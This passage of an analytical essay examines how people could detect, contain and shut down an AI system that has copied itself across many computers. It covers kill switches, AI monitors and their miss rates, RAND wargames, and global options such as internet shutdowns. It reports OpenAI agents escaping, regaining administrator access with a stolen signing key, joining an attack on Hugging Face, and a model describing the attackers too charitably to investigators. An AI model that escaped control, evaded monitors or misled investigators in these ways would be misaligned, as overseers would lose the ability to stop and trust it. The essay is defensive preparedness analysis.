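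A larger problem is that the record includes only the cases that somebody noticed. If people eventually discover a share *p* of all incidents, the number they miss is

missed incidents = known incidents × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

Nobody knows what share of incidents people discover. If it is half, they miss one incident for every one they find, and if it is a tenth, they miss nine. The share is probably lower for quiet attackers than for agents that crash the service they are using. The most recent months will also look safer than they were, because an incident like the one at the Medicare portal can take months to discover.

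We cannot judge from these cases how often people succeed in stopping a harmful system. People have stopped nearly every agent they know broke into a network, but an agent that nobody has noticed could still be running and would not be counted.

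## Shutting down a system that has spread

To stop an AI system that has copied itself onto many computers, people have to detect the harm and attribute it to the right system and to anyone who may be directing that system. They then have to contain the system so that it cannot reach more machines, and eradicate it by deleting every copy that could start again.

In July 2026 OpenAI could stop all of its agents itself, because they ran on its hardware. If a system had spread to other people's machines, no single owner could stop all of it.

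### How copies multiply the work

Each extra copy leaves traces, so it becomes easier to notice that something is wrong but much harder to find the whole system. The copies may be on networks with different owners and different monitoring, and some networks may not be monitored at all. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) points out that detection currently relies on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer. Neither would reveal a copy on a server the developer doesn't control.

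Harmful activity is harder to trace to its source when it comes from many machines, most of which belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Investigators in several countries may each see one small incident and not realise that they have a common cause. Containing the system requires every machine's owner to act, and a copy on the slowest owner's network can keep spreading after everyone else has finished.

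Eradication is the hardest task because it has to be complete. A simple model shows how much it depends on containment:

copies next week = copies this week × weekly growth × (1 − share removed)

Suppose a system starts with 1,000 running copies, and the number of copies doubles every week unless people contain the system. The table shows how long it takes until about one copy is left.

| Share of copies removed each week | If copies double weekly | If containment stops all copying |
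|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | Never (numbers grow) | 14 weeks |
| 50% | Never (numbers hold steady) | 10 weeks |
| 75% | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 90% | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |

If uncontained copies double every week, deleting half of them each week only keeps their number constant. Deleting 90 per cent a week would reduce 1,000 copies to eight in three weeks, but if the search stopped then, there would be about 1,000 again seven weeks later.

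The assumed doubling rate is probably too fast for a large model. Each copy of a trillion-parameter model needs roughly one server with eight accelerators, so 1,000 copies would have to use about 8,000 accelerators without the owners noticing. On the other hand, the share of copies removed each week would not stay constant, as assumed here. It would fall over time, because people would find the conspicuous copies first and have more trouble with the rest.

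It also counts only running copies. The parameters of such a model would fit on a portable drive, so nobody could be certain of having found every stored copy. A stored copy does nothing until a person or a program loads it onto suitable hardware, which could happen years later.

People may therefore be unable to eradicate the system even when they are winning. They might still prevent a catastrophe by keeping the number of running copies very low, much as health services control many diseases they cannot eliminate, but they would have to keep doing so.

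### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that keeps its model's parameters private can at least withdraw the copies it controls. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and of models derived from it. It moved their saved versions into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

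The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut down every copy. It can take down the official download page, but people who have already downloaded the parameters keep them. Some will have passed them on or stored them offline. Others will have trained altered versions, so investigators could not find every version by searching for one file. A new law could make possession illegal, and most companies would probably comply, but the remaining copies would still work.

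Open-weight models also make detection and attribution harder. Thousands of people run popular open-weight models for ordinary reasons, so investigators would learn very little from finding one on a stranger's server, whereas finding OpenAI's private research model there would show them that something had gone badly wrong. Somani and colleagues add that people can use and modify open-weight models with little oversight, so a dangerous change may go unnoticed.

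Publishing a model's weights can also help defenders, as it helped Hugging Face's staff in July. But a publisher has to consider such benefits before release, because it cannot take the model back. If an open-weight model became dangerous, people would have to protect its likely targets and restrict the hardware available to it.

### Servers, credentials and power

The simplest way to stop a copy is for the server's operator to end the program. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders terminated six workloads created by the agents and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to exchange messages. Ending a program is quick and leaves other users' work running. It is less reliable once an AI has administrator access, because the command to stop may pass through software the AI controls.

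Responders can also revoke the passwords and digital keys that a system uses to reach data, accounts and rented computers. To do this, they need to know which credentials a copy relies on, but not where it is running. Revoking credentials one by one may not be enough, however. The agents that regained administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July did so with a key that the software store used to sign credentials. Removing their accounts would have achieved little while the store still accepted that key.

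Cutting the power to a data centre stops any software running inside. The operator also has to switch off the batteries and backup generators, and everyone else who uses the building loses service, perhaps including a hospital or the investigators. The files on the discs survive, so the system may start again if engineers restore power before checking or wiping the discs.

All of these measures require someone with authority over the right machines to be willing to act. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* proposes giving remote switches for data centres and networks to several parties, including company leaders, board members and politicians, so that any one of them could shut down a developer's systems. The United States and China might even hold switches for each other's leading laboratories, with an international agency checking that the switches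 worked.

Shared switches would help if a company were reluctant to interrupt its own business. They would also create more opportunities for accidents, blackmail and theft, and a government might worry that its rival would use the switch during an unrelated dispute. The post concedes that a superintelligence could probably stop people from using such switches, but argues that they could be invaluable against a weaker system. That seems right for copies in known data centres, but the switches would not stop a copy that has already left.

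### Company shutdown systems in September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expanded its use of AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning and check its actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

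The rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. It would have required responders to pause the test after the alert of 27 June, because they knew the alert was real. If both deadlines are met, a pause would also come within about an hour, much sooner than OpenAI managed after the alert of 19 July.

The rule still depends on people following it under pressure. If most alerts are false, staff may start to dismiss them too quickly. They may also hesitate to pause an expensive training run on weak evidence. OpenAI is building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and tools to halt every test of a given type across the company. The company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

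Anthropic has concentrated on whether AI monitors can recognise sabotage. Axios reports that the company's monitoring system was tested ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It detected eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. It must have caught the other 12 on some trials and not others, so its overall detection rate was between 23 and 47 per cent.

The monitor missed the same half of the 40 attacks in all ten tries, so running it more often would not have helped with those. If it had had an even chance of noticing each attack on each try, it would almost certainly have caught all 40 at least once. The attacks were deliberately difficult, and the figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been patched.

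MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to stop a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a customer's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims the agent stays stopped even if it tries to evade the shutdown. That may be true of agents that work through the company's software, but the product could not stop a copy running on somebody else's hardware with other credentials.

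The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed a more ambitious switch in 2024. AI chips would stop working without a valid licence, so responders could stop a harmful system without finding every copy, by refusing to renew the licences. If each licence lasted 30 days, no copy could run on those chips for more than 30 days after renewals stopped.

Axios reports that chips with similar controls exist, but the institute thinks they would need much stronger protection against tampering. The countries with access to the technology would also have to agree to put it in every advanced chip. Older chips would keep working for years, and if responders did not know which chips the system was using, they might have to stop legitimate users' chips too. Whoever issued the licences would become an obvious target for a rogue AI, or for a government that wanted to disable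 a rival's computers. Licensed chips could be very useful in the long run, but they are unlikely to help against a system that spreads in the next year or two.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

A government attacked from unknown computers has a harder decision than a company trying to stop its own system, because the company does not have to ask who is responsible. RAND examined the government's decision in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each two-hour run had two turns and a different group of players, who acted as the US president's senior national security advisers.

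In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had struck robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people were dead in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

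The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They did not think the United States could do both. Mobilising against China would make cooperation very difficult, and the agents would keep spreading in the meantime.

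The players therefore considered rapid attribution very important. In the exercise, they learned what was responsible after a week, which may have been unrealistically fast. OpenAI took longer than that to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, even though it had the agents' records.

The players suggested some measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Most of these are forms of containment, so a government could begin containment before it finished attribution, and waiting would be a mistake given how quickly copies might multiply.

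However, the players doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether anyone could switch off the dangerous ones without switching off everything. Private companies own most of the equipment, and foreign manufacturers made some of it. The players also worried that disconnecting infrastructure would cause wider harm, because people depend on it. Some wanted manufacturers to build physical switches into their machines, in case the software was already compromised.

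Responders would also need a way to talk to one another. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. *Non-technical strategies* compares this to chess in which one player sees the whole board and the other sees only their own pieces and the opponent's pawns. Secure meeting rooms and separate communication lines would reduce that advantage, but only if governments had set them up beforehand.

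Many players thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about the real chance of stopping such a system, because the designers had already decided that the agents had spread worldwide. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 player places across the runs. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and none had served at the most senior level.

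The exercise is better evidence that governments are unprepared, and other work supports this. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that players without agreed thresholds for a national crisis spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its own model. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in companies' safety frameworks either. These gaps would be fairly easy to fill before a crisis.

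### Measures with global reach

If a system had already spread around the world, shutting down data centres one by one might be too slow. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States might use alone, at short notice and on a global scale: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computers.

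He deliberately left out local measures, such as separating networks or cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he thinks these would probably be critical to any overall strategy. He also assumed an extreme threat, a globally distributed AI that might be able to function without human maintainers. A marginally superhuman system that still depended on people to run its power stations would be easier to stop.

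**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and perhaps destroy the components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal walls would cut the field inside to a tenth. Data centres may have similar protection, and many devices have some defence against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

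One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. The number of warheads needed is therefore roughly

detonations = area to cover ÷ 100,000 km²

Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. Bigger warheads would not help much, because the field stops getting stronger above a certain yield. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long.

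The pulse would be more likely to wreck electricity grids than well-protected computers. That might stop the AI, but it would also deprive people of the power and communications they needed to fight whatever survived. Other nuclear powers would have good reason to think that an American first strike had begun, and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse would be viable only under conditions that are extremely unlikely to occur together. Where people know which data centres to target, cutting their power would stop the AI with far less risk.

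An internet shutdown would try to contain the AI by stopping it from copying itself and coordinating its copies. One approach would target routing, the system networks use to exchange information about where to send data. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control most of these companies simultaneously, and many are abroad. Automatic systems might also start repairing the damage.

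Another approach would target the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. At its top are 13 root name servers run by 12 organisations, nine based in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Having so few operators makes this approach seem more manageable, but the servers have nearly 2,000 working copies around the world. Other computers also store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A larger problem is that an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist only for people's convenience.

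People could also physically disconnect the internet, which has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disconnecting everything in time would be impossible. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

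An incomplete network shutdown could still be useful against a large model. If connections ran at a hundredth of their usual speed, copying a trillion-parameter model would take more than nine days instead of a couple of hours. This would hinder the system's spread much more than coordination between existing copies, because instructions take up very little data.

Shutting down the internet would do enormous harm to people, because finance, public safety and much essential infrastructure depend on it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to eradicate the existing copies, and coordinate that work without the internet.

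Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool for use against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He finds these tools more promising than the other options, but nobody has shown that either would work.

Digital vermin would have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Ideally, people would be able to switch them off afterwards, but the rogue AI might discover the off switch and use it first. A hunter/killer AI might need a great deal of independence to defeat an opponent with no restrictions, but that would make it harder to control, and people could end up with two rogue systems. Its operators could give it whole data centres, which would be an important advantage over a rogue AI that had to scavenge for hardware.

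Vermeer suggests combining the measures, for instance by sending AI tools first, then shutting down the internet to limit the spread, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. But containment should come early, because any delay lets the system make more copies, and the AI tools need the internet to reach those copies. Responders might have to leave some connections open for their own tools while trying to keep the rogue AI off those connections.

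He draws three conclusions:

1. Existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide.
2. Governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, because sudden action by one country is risky and probably insufficient.
3. Preventing such a crisis is especially important, since people may have no effective way to end it.

The first conclusion is convincing for the drastic measures he examined. People might still be able to stop a widespread system, because he did not assess the local measures that responders would normally try first. His second conclusion suggests how these local measures might work together. If many countries had prepared in advance, each could shut down the copies on its own territory, and nobody would need a weapon that reached the whole world.

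### The shutdown that took months

A coordinated international shutdown failed in a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence. One of the players describes the exercise in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post in AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter, The Real AI. The AI went openly rogue, which gave the players an unmistakable warning, and governments around the world responded by unplugging all the servers.

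The shutdown took the players a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and they had switched off all the AI systems that might have competed with it. At the end of the game, the players largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find a way to expand its power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people.

The players judged that this defeat would come next, rather than acting it out, and the post describes the survivor as a "rogue superintelligence". Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that Krueger spent six months helping to establish Britain's AI Safety Institute and believes human extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course.

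Exercises based on *AI 2027* also tend to assume rapid progress. Steven Adler, who played the AI in one of them, describes its rules in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable every round, including at training stronger successors. If the Washington exercise worked the same way, a shutdown lasting a few months would have given the AI time to become much more dangerous.

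The argument that a system can't be shut down once it has spread is far less persuasive for a marginally superhuman system. Suppose it survived on three servers with 24 accelerators in total, and each server ran about 100 agents. It would have the workforce of a medium-sized company, able to work day and night. It could steal money, break into networks and pay people to help. But it could hardly train a much stronger successor on so little hardware, and it would still rely on people for electricity and spare parts. Building an advanced secret base would be very difficult.

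The AI in the exercise would not need to be superintelligent to survive the players' attempt to shut it down. Governments might need months to agree on a shutdown and carry it out, while a copy of a large model could move to another server in a few hours. Even a system no cleverer than a good human hacker might escape in that time. It is therefore plausible that eradication would fail, as it did in the exercise, but whether the surviving system would then win depends heavily on how capable it was.

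A weaker copy that survived the shutdown could still become dangerous by waiting. People would want to restart their data centres, and each restart would give the copy another chance to find hardware. If people later automated power stations and chip factories, the copy might also no longer need human workers. They would have to keep searching as they rebuilt, without a reliable way to tell when the last copy was gone.

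## Defending with other AI systems and stronger infrastructure

In a gradual takeoff, other developers would have systems about as capable as any harmful one, and many of these might be aligned, meaning they do what their users want. People could use the aligned systems to fight the harmful one, or to repair weaknesses before it could exploit them.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gave a reason to expect that aligned systems could compete with unaligned ones. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one that works about as well. He means "flexible" influence, such as money or computing power, which its owner can later use for almost anything. An AI and a charity may want completely different futures, but both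 would benefit from getting rich first, so each can copy the other's methods.

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

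Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people with aligned AI control the rest. Those people can be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI. If every group competes as well as the unaligned AI does, each can expect an equal share of future influence, so people can expect to keep 99 per cent in total.

That 99 per cent is an average, however. It could mean that people are sure to keep nearly all influence, or that they have a 99 per cent chance of keeping all of it and a 1 per cent chance of losing it all to a takeover. Under this argument, the two outcomes are equally good, even though the second includes a risk of takeover.

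### Strategies that people cannot copy

Christiano discusses many exceptions. For example, people may be unable to make aligned AI as capable as unaligned AI. They may also care less than an AI does about the distant future, and so spend resources that the AI would save. In the comments, he added that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI "that seemed like a good idea at the time".

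A more immediate problem is keeping people alive. An AI that did not care who survived could release a deadly disease, and people could not protect themselves by releasing another. Even 99 times the attacker's resources would help only if people could turn them into vaccines and clean air quickly enough. Christiano suggested that, in the worst case, aligned AI might preserve people's minds on computers until the conflict ended, but nobody can do this now. People are better protected by an early harmful system's dependence on human workers.

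People may also be too slow to let their AI compete. In a comment on Christiano's post, the computer scientist Wei Dai traced many of the exceptions to a conflict between obeying users and winning. An AI that obeys its users even when they are mistaken will do worse than one that ignores them, and users cannot copy a strategy they do not understand.

Christiano replied that users need not choose every move. They could tell an AI to make money while keeping them in control of the company and its profits. This would save a lot of time, but they would still need a way to check that they were in control. Checking might be very difficult with a much more capable AI. With a marginally superhuman one, they could at least have other systems and human experts examine its work.

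### Software

Attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of software, because both have to understand a program to find its flaws. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* points out that a criminal hacker who changes sides can therefore contribute to computer security. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, notes in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that most people who look for flaws are on the defenders' side.

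But defenders have to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. If a program has 100 flaws and its developers have a 99 per cent chance of fixing each, they will fix them all only about 37 per cent of the time. OpenAI had this problem in July 2026, when its agents escaped again soon after the company had repaired its software store.

Defenders can benefit when both sides use the same AI model. Suppose the model finds 90 of a program's 100 flaws. Developers who run it before release can fix those 90, and an attacker who runs it later will find little that is new. If the two sides instead used different tools that each found a random 90, the attacker would find about nine of the ten flaws the developers missed. Defenders therefore gain a lot from getting each new model before attackers do, and lose much of that advantage if the attacker's model is a generation ahead.

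Defenders also have to install the repairs. PauseAI argues that spreading a patch takes longer than attacking, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw is. A hospital may be unable to update an old scanner. AI can write a patch in minutes, but somebody still has to test it on equipment that must not stop working.

For some software, mathematical proof offers better protection than endless patching. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, proved that its code does what they specified, which rules out large classes of attack. Such proofs take specialists a lot of work, which AI's progress in formal mathematics could greatly reduce. However, a proof doesn't protect against an attacker with a stolen password.

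Both sides used AI in the Hugging Face attack, but commercial models' safety rules hindered only the defenders. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a similar legal imbalance, in which defensive AI must obey laws that hostile AI can ignore.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND questions whether AI generally favours attackers. In software it may well favour defenders in the long run, since they can inspect and rewrite their own code, but the dangerous period is before they have done so.

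### Biology

Biological attacks look harder to defend against, because a disease copies itself and people cannot be patched like software. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI could make it easier to create new pathogens. A better vaccine design helps only once factories have made the vaccine and people have received it.

An outbreak that began with 100 infections would reach everyone on Earth after about 26 doublings, which would take about 11 weeks if it kept doubling every three days. An attacker who infected 10,000 people at the start would shorten that by 20 days. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to their first approval in Britain and the United States. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of people to infect, but a vaccine on that timetable would still come much too late.

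Defenders do not have to wait for a vaccine, however. If each infected person would normally infect *R* others, an outbreak shrinks once people block enough of those infections:

share of infections to block > 1 − 1 ÷ *R*

Stopping a disease with an *R* of 3 requires blocking two-thirds of infections, and stopping one with an *R* of 10 requires blocking nine-tenths. Suppose air filters, masks and reduced contact each block half of the infections that would otherwise occur. Together they block 87.5 per cent, enough to stop any disease with an *R* below 8. None of these measures requires knowing the pathogen, so people can prepare them before an attack.

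Masks help in a biological attack only if people know it has happened. A disease that spread for weeks before causing symptoms could infect millions of people before anyone put on a mask. Routine genetic sequencing of wastewater or air samples might reveal it earlier. Stockpiled respirators would matter most for the people who run power stations, water systems and food deliveries, because other people can stay at home only while those services continue.

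In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises the *AI 2027* scenario for giving only one side the benefits of AI. He points out that even its pessimistic version has AI curing cancer and ageing by 2029. A world with such medicine should also have far better defences against disease, perhaps including wearable devices that make and inject treatments as needed.

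This is a fair objection to that scenario, but it is less useful for the next few years. A marginally superhuman system might help someone create a disease before other systems have transformed medicine. Filters and respirators, however, already exist. The main obstacles are cost and the difficulty of persuading people to prepare for something that may never happen.

Strong defences in one field only partly compensate for weak ones in another. Secure software could stop a rogue AI from placing laboratory orders under a stolen identity, but it couldn't stop a disease that was already spreading. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends several layers of protection for this reason, but says that an attacker who wins in one sufficiently important field could defeat all of them.

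### Hardening infrastructure in advance

People can also be protected by limiting a harmful system's opportunities. *Option control* describes the ideal case as one in which no course of action open to an AI has more than a trivial chance of leading to takeover. People would then not need to know whether the AI wanted to take over.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND suggest building defences on limits that even a superintelligence would face. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Each time AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add another defence. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

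Defenders can use a one-time pad to keep messages secret even from an AI that can invent new physics. The pad is a truly random key, as long as the message, which they use once and then destroy. Every possible message of the same length fits the encrypted text equally well, so the AI can't work out the right one from that text alone, however intelligent it is.

AIvan could still persuade Alice to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose splitting control among several people, so that an attacker has to persuade all of them. If three people must agree and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving in, the attacker succeeds one time in a thousand. An AI with many copies could try a thousand such sites and would have a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one. But about 2,700 people would refuse, and any of them could raise the alarm.

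The two researchers present all this as a hypothesis that needs testing. They claim only that good safeguards could slow an attacker and make it easier to detect, not that perfect defence is possible.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which rejected RAND's earlier work on extinction, is more sympathetic to hardening but doubts these particular measures. People have already defeated some of them. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges even though their operators had kept them off the internet. The Observatory also thinks the approach relies on a slow takeoff, because repeated security checks could take years, and finds the number of things to protect daunting. An attacker might kill 1 per cent of the population and frighten everyone else into submission, using weapons, poisoned water, hacked cars or something nobody had thought of.

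Still, the Observatory thinks the idea is worth pursuing because it would protect people from AI no matter who controls it. Alignment may not, because a careless or malicious user can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A hardened water system is safer whether the attacker is a rogue AI, a terrorist or a company trying to seize power. The Observatory's suggestions include giving fewer people access to dangerous weapons and critical controls, and requiring more of them to agree before anyone can use either.

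Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become normal as AI agents enter systems that are already too complex for anyone to foresee every failure. He advises infrastructure operators to limit what agents can do, watch for unusual behaviour and keep manual or older methods working in case they can no longer trust the AI. Maintaining these backups costs money every year and may look wasteful until someone needs them, but without them, shutting down a harmful AI could also shut down the water supply.

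Data centres are a particular problem because many customers share them, and operators may struggle to tell whose AI is misbehaving. Jackson wants operators to be able to isolate one system without turning off the rest. He also warns that local officials may not have clear authority to cut a data centre's power, even though firefighters can cut power to a burning building. Without preparation, officials and companies might not be able to work out in time what to shut down.

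A company may decide that protection isn't worth paying for if an attacker can still reach it through a careless supplier. Jackson notes that businesses faced the same problem after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and that the proposed solution was to act together. He adds that they also have a selfish reason to act, because a firm or country that suffers fewer AI accidents keeps more of the benefits of AI and may overtake a rival that adopted it first. This partly answers the Observatory's worry that nobody will harden anything until more people fear extinction. But the incentive is strongest for frequent, moderate accidents and much weaker for a catastrophe that no insurer could cover.

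In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) address rivalry between countries. They want the United States to be able to withstand whatever happens on the way to human-level general AI, without having to win the race or slow it down. A country has less reason to rush if it expects to survive coming second. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the measures that stabilised nuclear rivalry in the Cold War, and recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

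Less intense competition in AI would give developers more time to work on safety, and some military defences would also work against a rogue AI. But a more resilient AI industry could make a rogue AI harder to stop. Data centres that can survive an enemy's attempt to disable them might also survive their own government's attempt to shut them down, unless their builders include a secure way to switch off individual systems.

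These defenses take time to build. Smith and colleagues report that the national security players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise prioritized stronger infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan, and wanted these in place before a crisis. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* recommends looking for "no regret" investments, which would be worthwhile even if the feared attack never came. Clean indoor air is a good example, because it also prevents ordinary infections.

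### Defenders that fail together

Several layers of defence help much less if a single problem can defeat them all. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this risk by comparing seven alignment methods against seven ways they might fail. Several methods might fail together if, for example, AI systems collude or developers will not accept the sacrifices needed to make them safe.

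The effect is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the chance that a common cause disables every layer, and *q* the chance that a layer otherwise fails by itself. With *n* layers,

chance that all fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

The table assumes that each layer has a 10 per cent chance of failing overall.

| Share of each layer's failures due to the common cause | Three layers all fail | Six layers all fail |
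|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| A tenth | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Half | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If even a tenth of the failures have a common cause, doubling the number of layers adds almost no protection. Replacing one AI monitor with a different kind of defence, such as a physical lock or a human inspector, would probably help more than adding three similar monitors.

AI defenders might also side with the attacker. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* points out that in the scenario, the best AI systems are allied with each other, and people rely on them to invent defences. The systems could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a poor one. The commenter adds that having more AI companies might not solve this, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

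The attack on Hugging Face gives this objection some support, because agents running on two different OpenAI models joined it, and one of those models later described the attackers too charitably to investigators. But both models came from one company, and nobody has shown that systems from rival companies would cooperate against people. The agents' cooperation to pass a test is also weak evidence that they would help each other take over the world.

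Defenders can reduce the risk by using models from different developers, checking some of the models' work without AI, and asking for results that are easy to verify. A dishonest AI could hide a flaw in a long security report, but it would have more trouble faking a mathematical proof that a separate, simple program checks, or an air filter that engineers can test with harmless particles.

### Giving AI control of the defence

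Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AI systems, even powerful ones, would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the defending systems enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or social resilience would solve these problems. The remaining options he describes are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building bad AI systems, or relying on friendly AI that people cannot correct.

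Relying on a friendly AI that people could not correct would mean giving up control to keep a rogue system from taking it. If the friendly AI's makers had misjudged its aims, it would already have the authority and resources that a rogue system would have to seize. Even a narrower weapon, such as the hunter/killer AI that Vermeer describes, carries some of this danger. Refusing to use AI is also risky, as the players in the Washington exercise found after they switched off every system that might have competed with the rogue one.

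How much control people would have to give up to defensive AI systems depends on how capable the attacker is. *Option control* examines the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. If that is true, people facing a superintelligence would have to trust another one to defend them. They could keep more control when facing a marginally superhuman system, because people with good tools can still understand and oppose much of what it does.

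Even then, the need for speed could force them to let an AI act on its own. An AI that could disconnect machines by itself could have stopped OpenAI's agents on 19 July much sooner than the staff did. It would need far less authority than an AI in charge of an entire war, but it would be a tempting target, since an attacker who controlled it could disconnect the defenders.

People can keep more control if AI does most of its defensive work before an attack. Engineers then have time to test patches, compare several systems' advice and reject designs that nobody understands. During an attack, they might have only minutes to decide whether to approve an AI's next move, and the quickest option might not be the safest.

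## The damage a stopped system could still do

The damage from a harmful AI system can keep growing after people stop it, because stopping it doesn't repair computers, cure infections or end a war that it has provoked.

Damage can continue after its cause is stopped, as an accident in July 2024 showed. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but airlines, hospitals and banks took days to recover because staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

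### A scale of harm

The NotPetya malware of June 2017 did more lasting damage. The White House blamed the Russian military and called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million and that, according to the security company ESET, 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. That share is probably more accurate for infected machines than for financial losses, since several of the largest known losses were at companies outside Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) puts the total cost at over $10 billion.

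The same report puts the economic cost of Covid-19 at over $10 trillion, a thousand times as much. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* estimates that there were 22.1 million more deaths than normal from 2020 to 2023, about 0.3 per cent of the world's population. Countries reported only 7 million Covid deaths. The rest were unrecorded Covid deaths and deaths from other effects of the pandemic, such as disrupted health care.

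| Level of harm | Rough size | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Costly incident | Few direct deaths, billions of dollars lost | NotPetya, CrowdStrike outage |
| Major disaster | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| Mass death | More than 1 million deaths | Covid-19, 22.1 million excess deaths |
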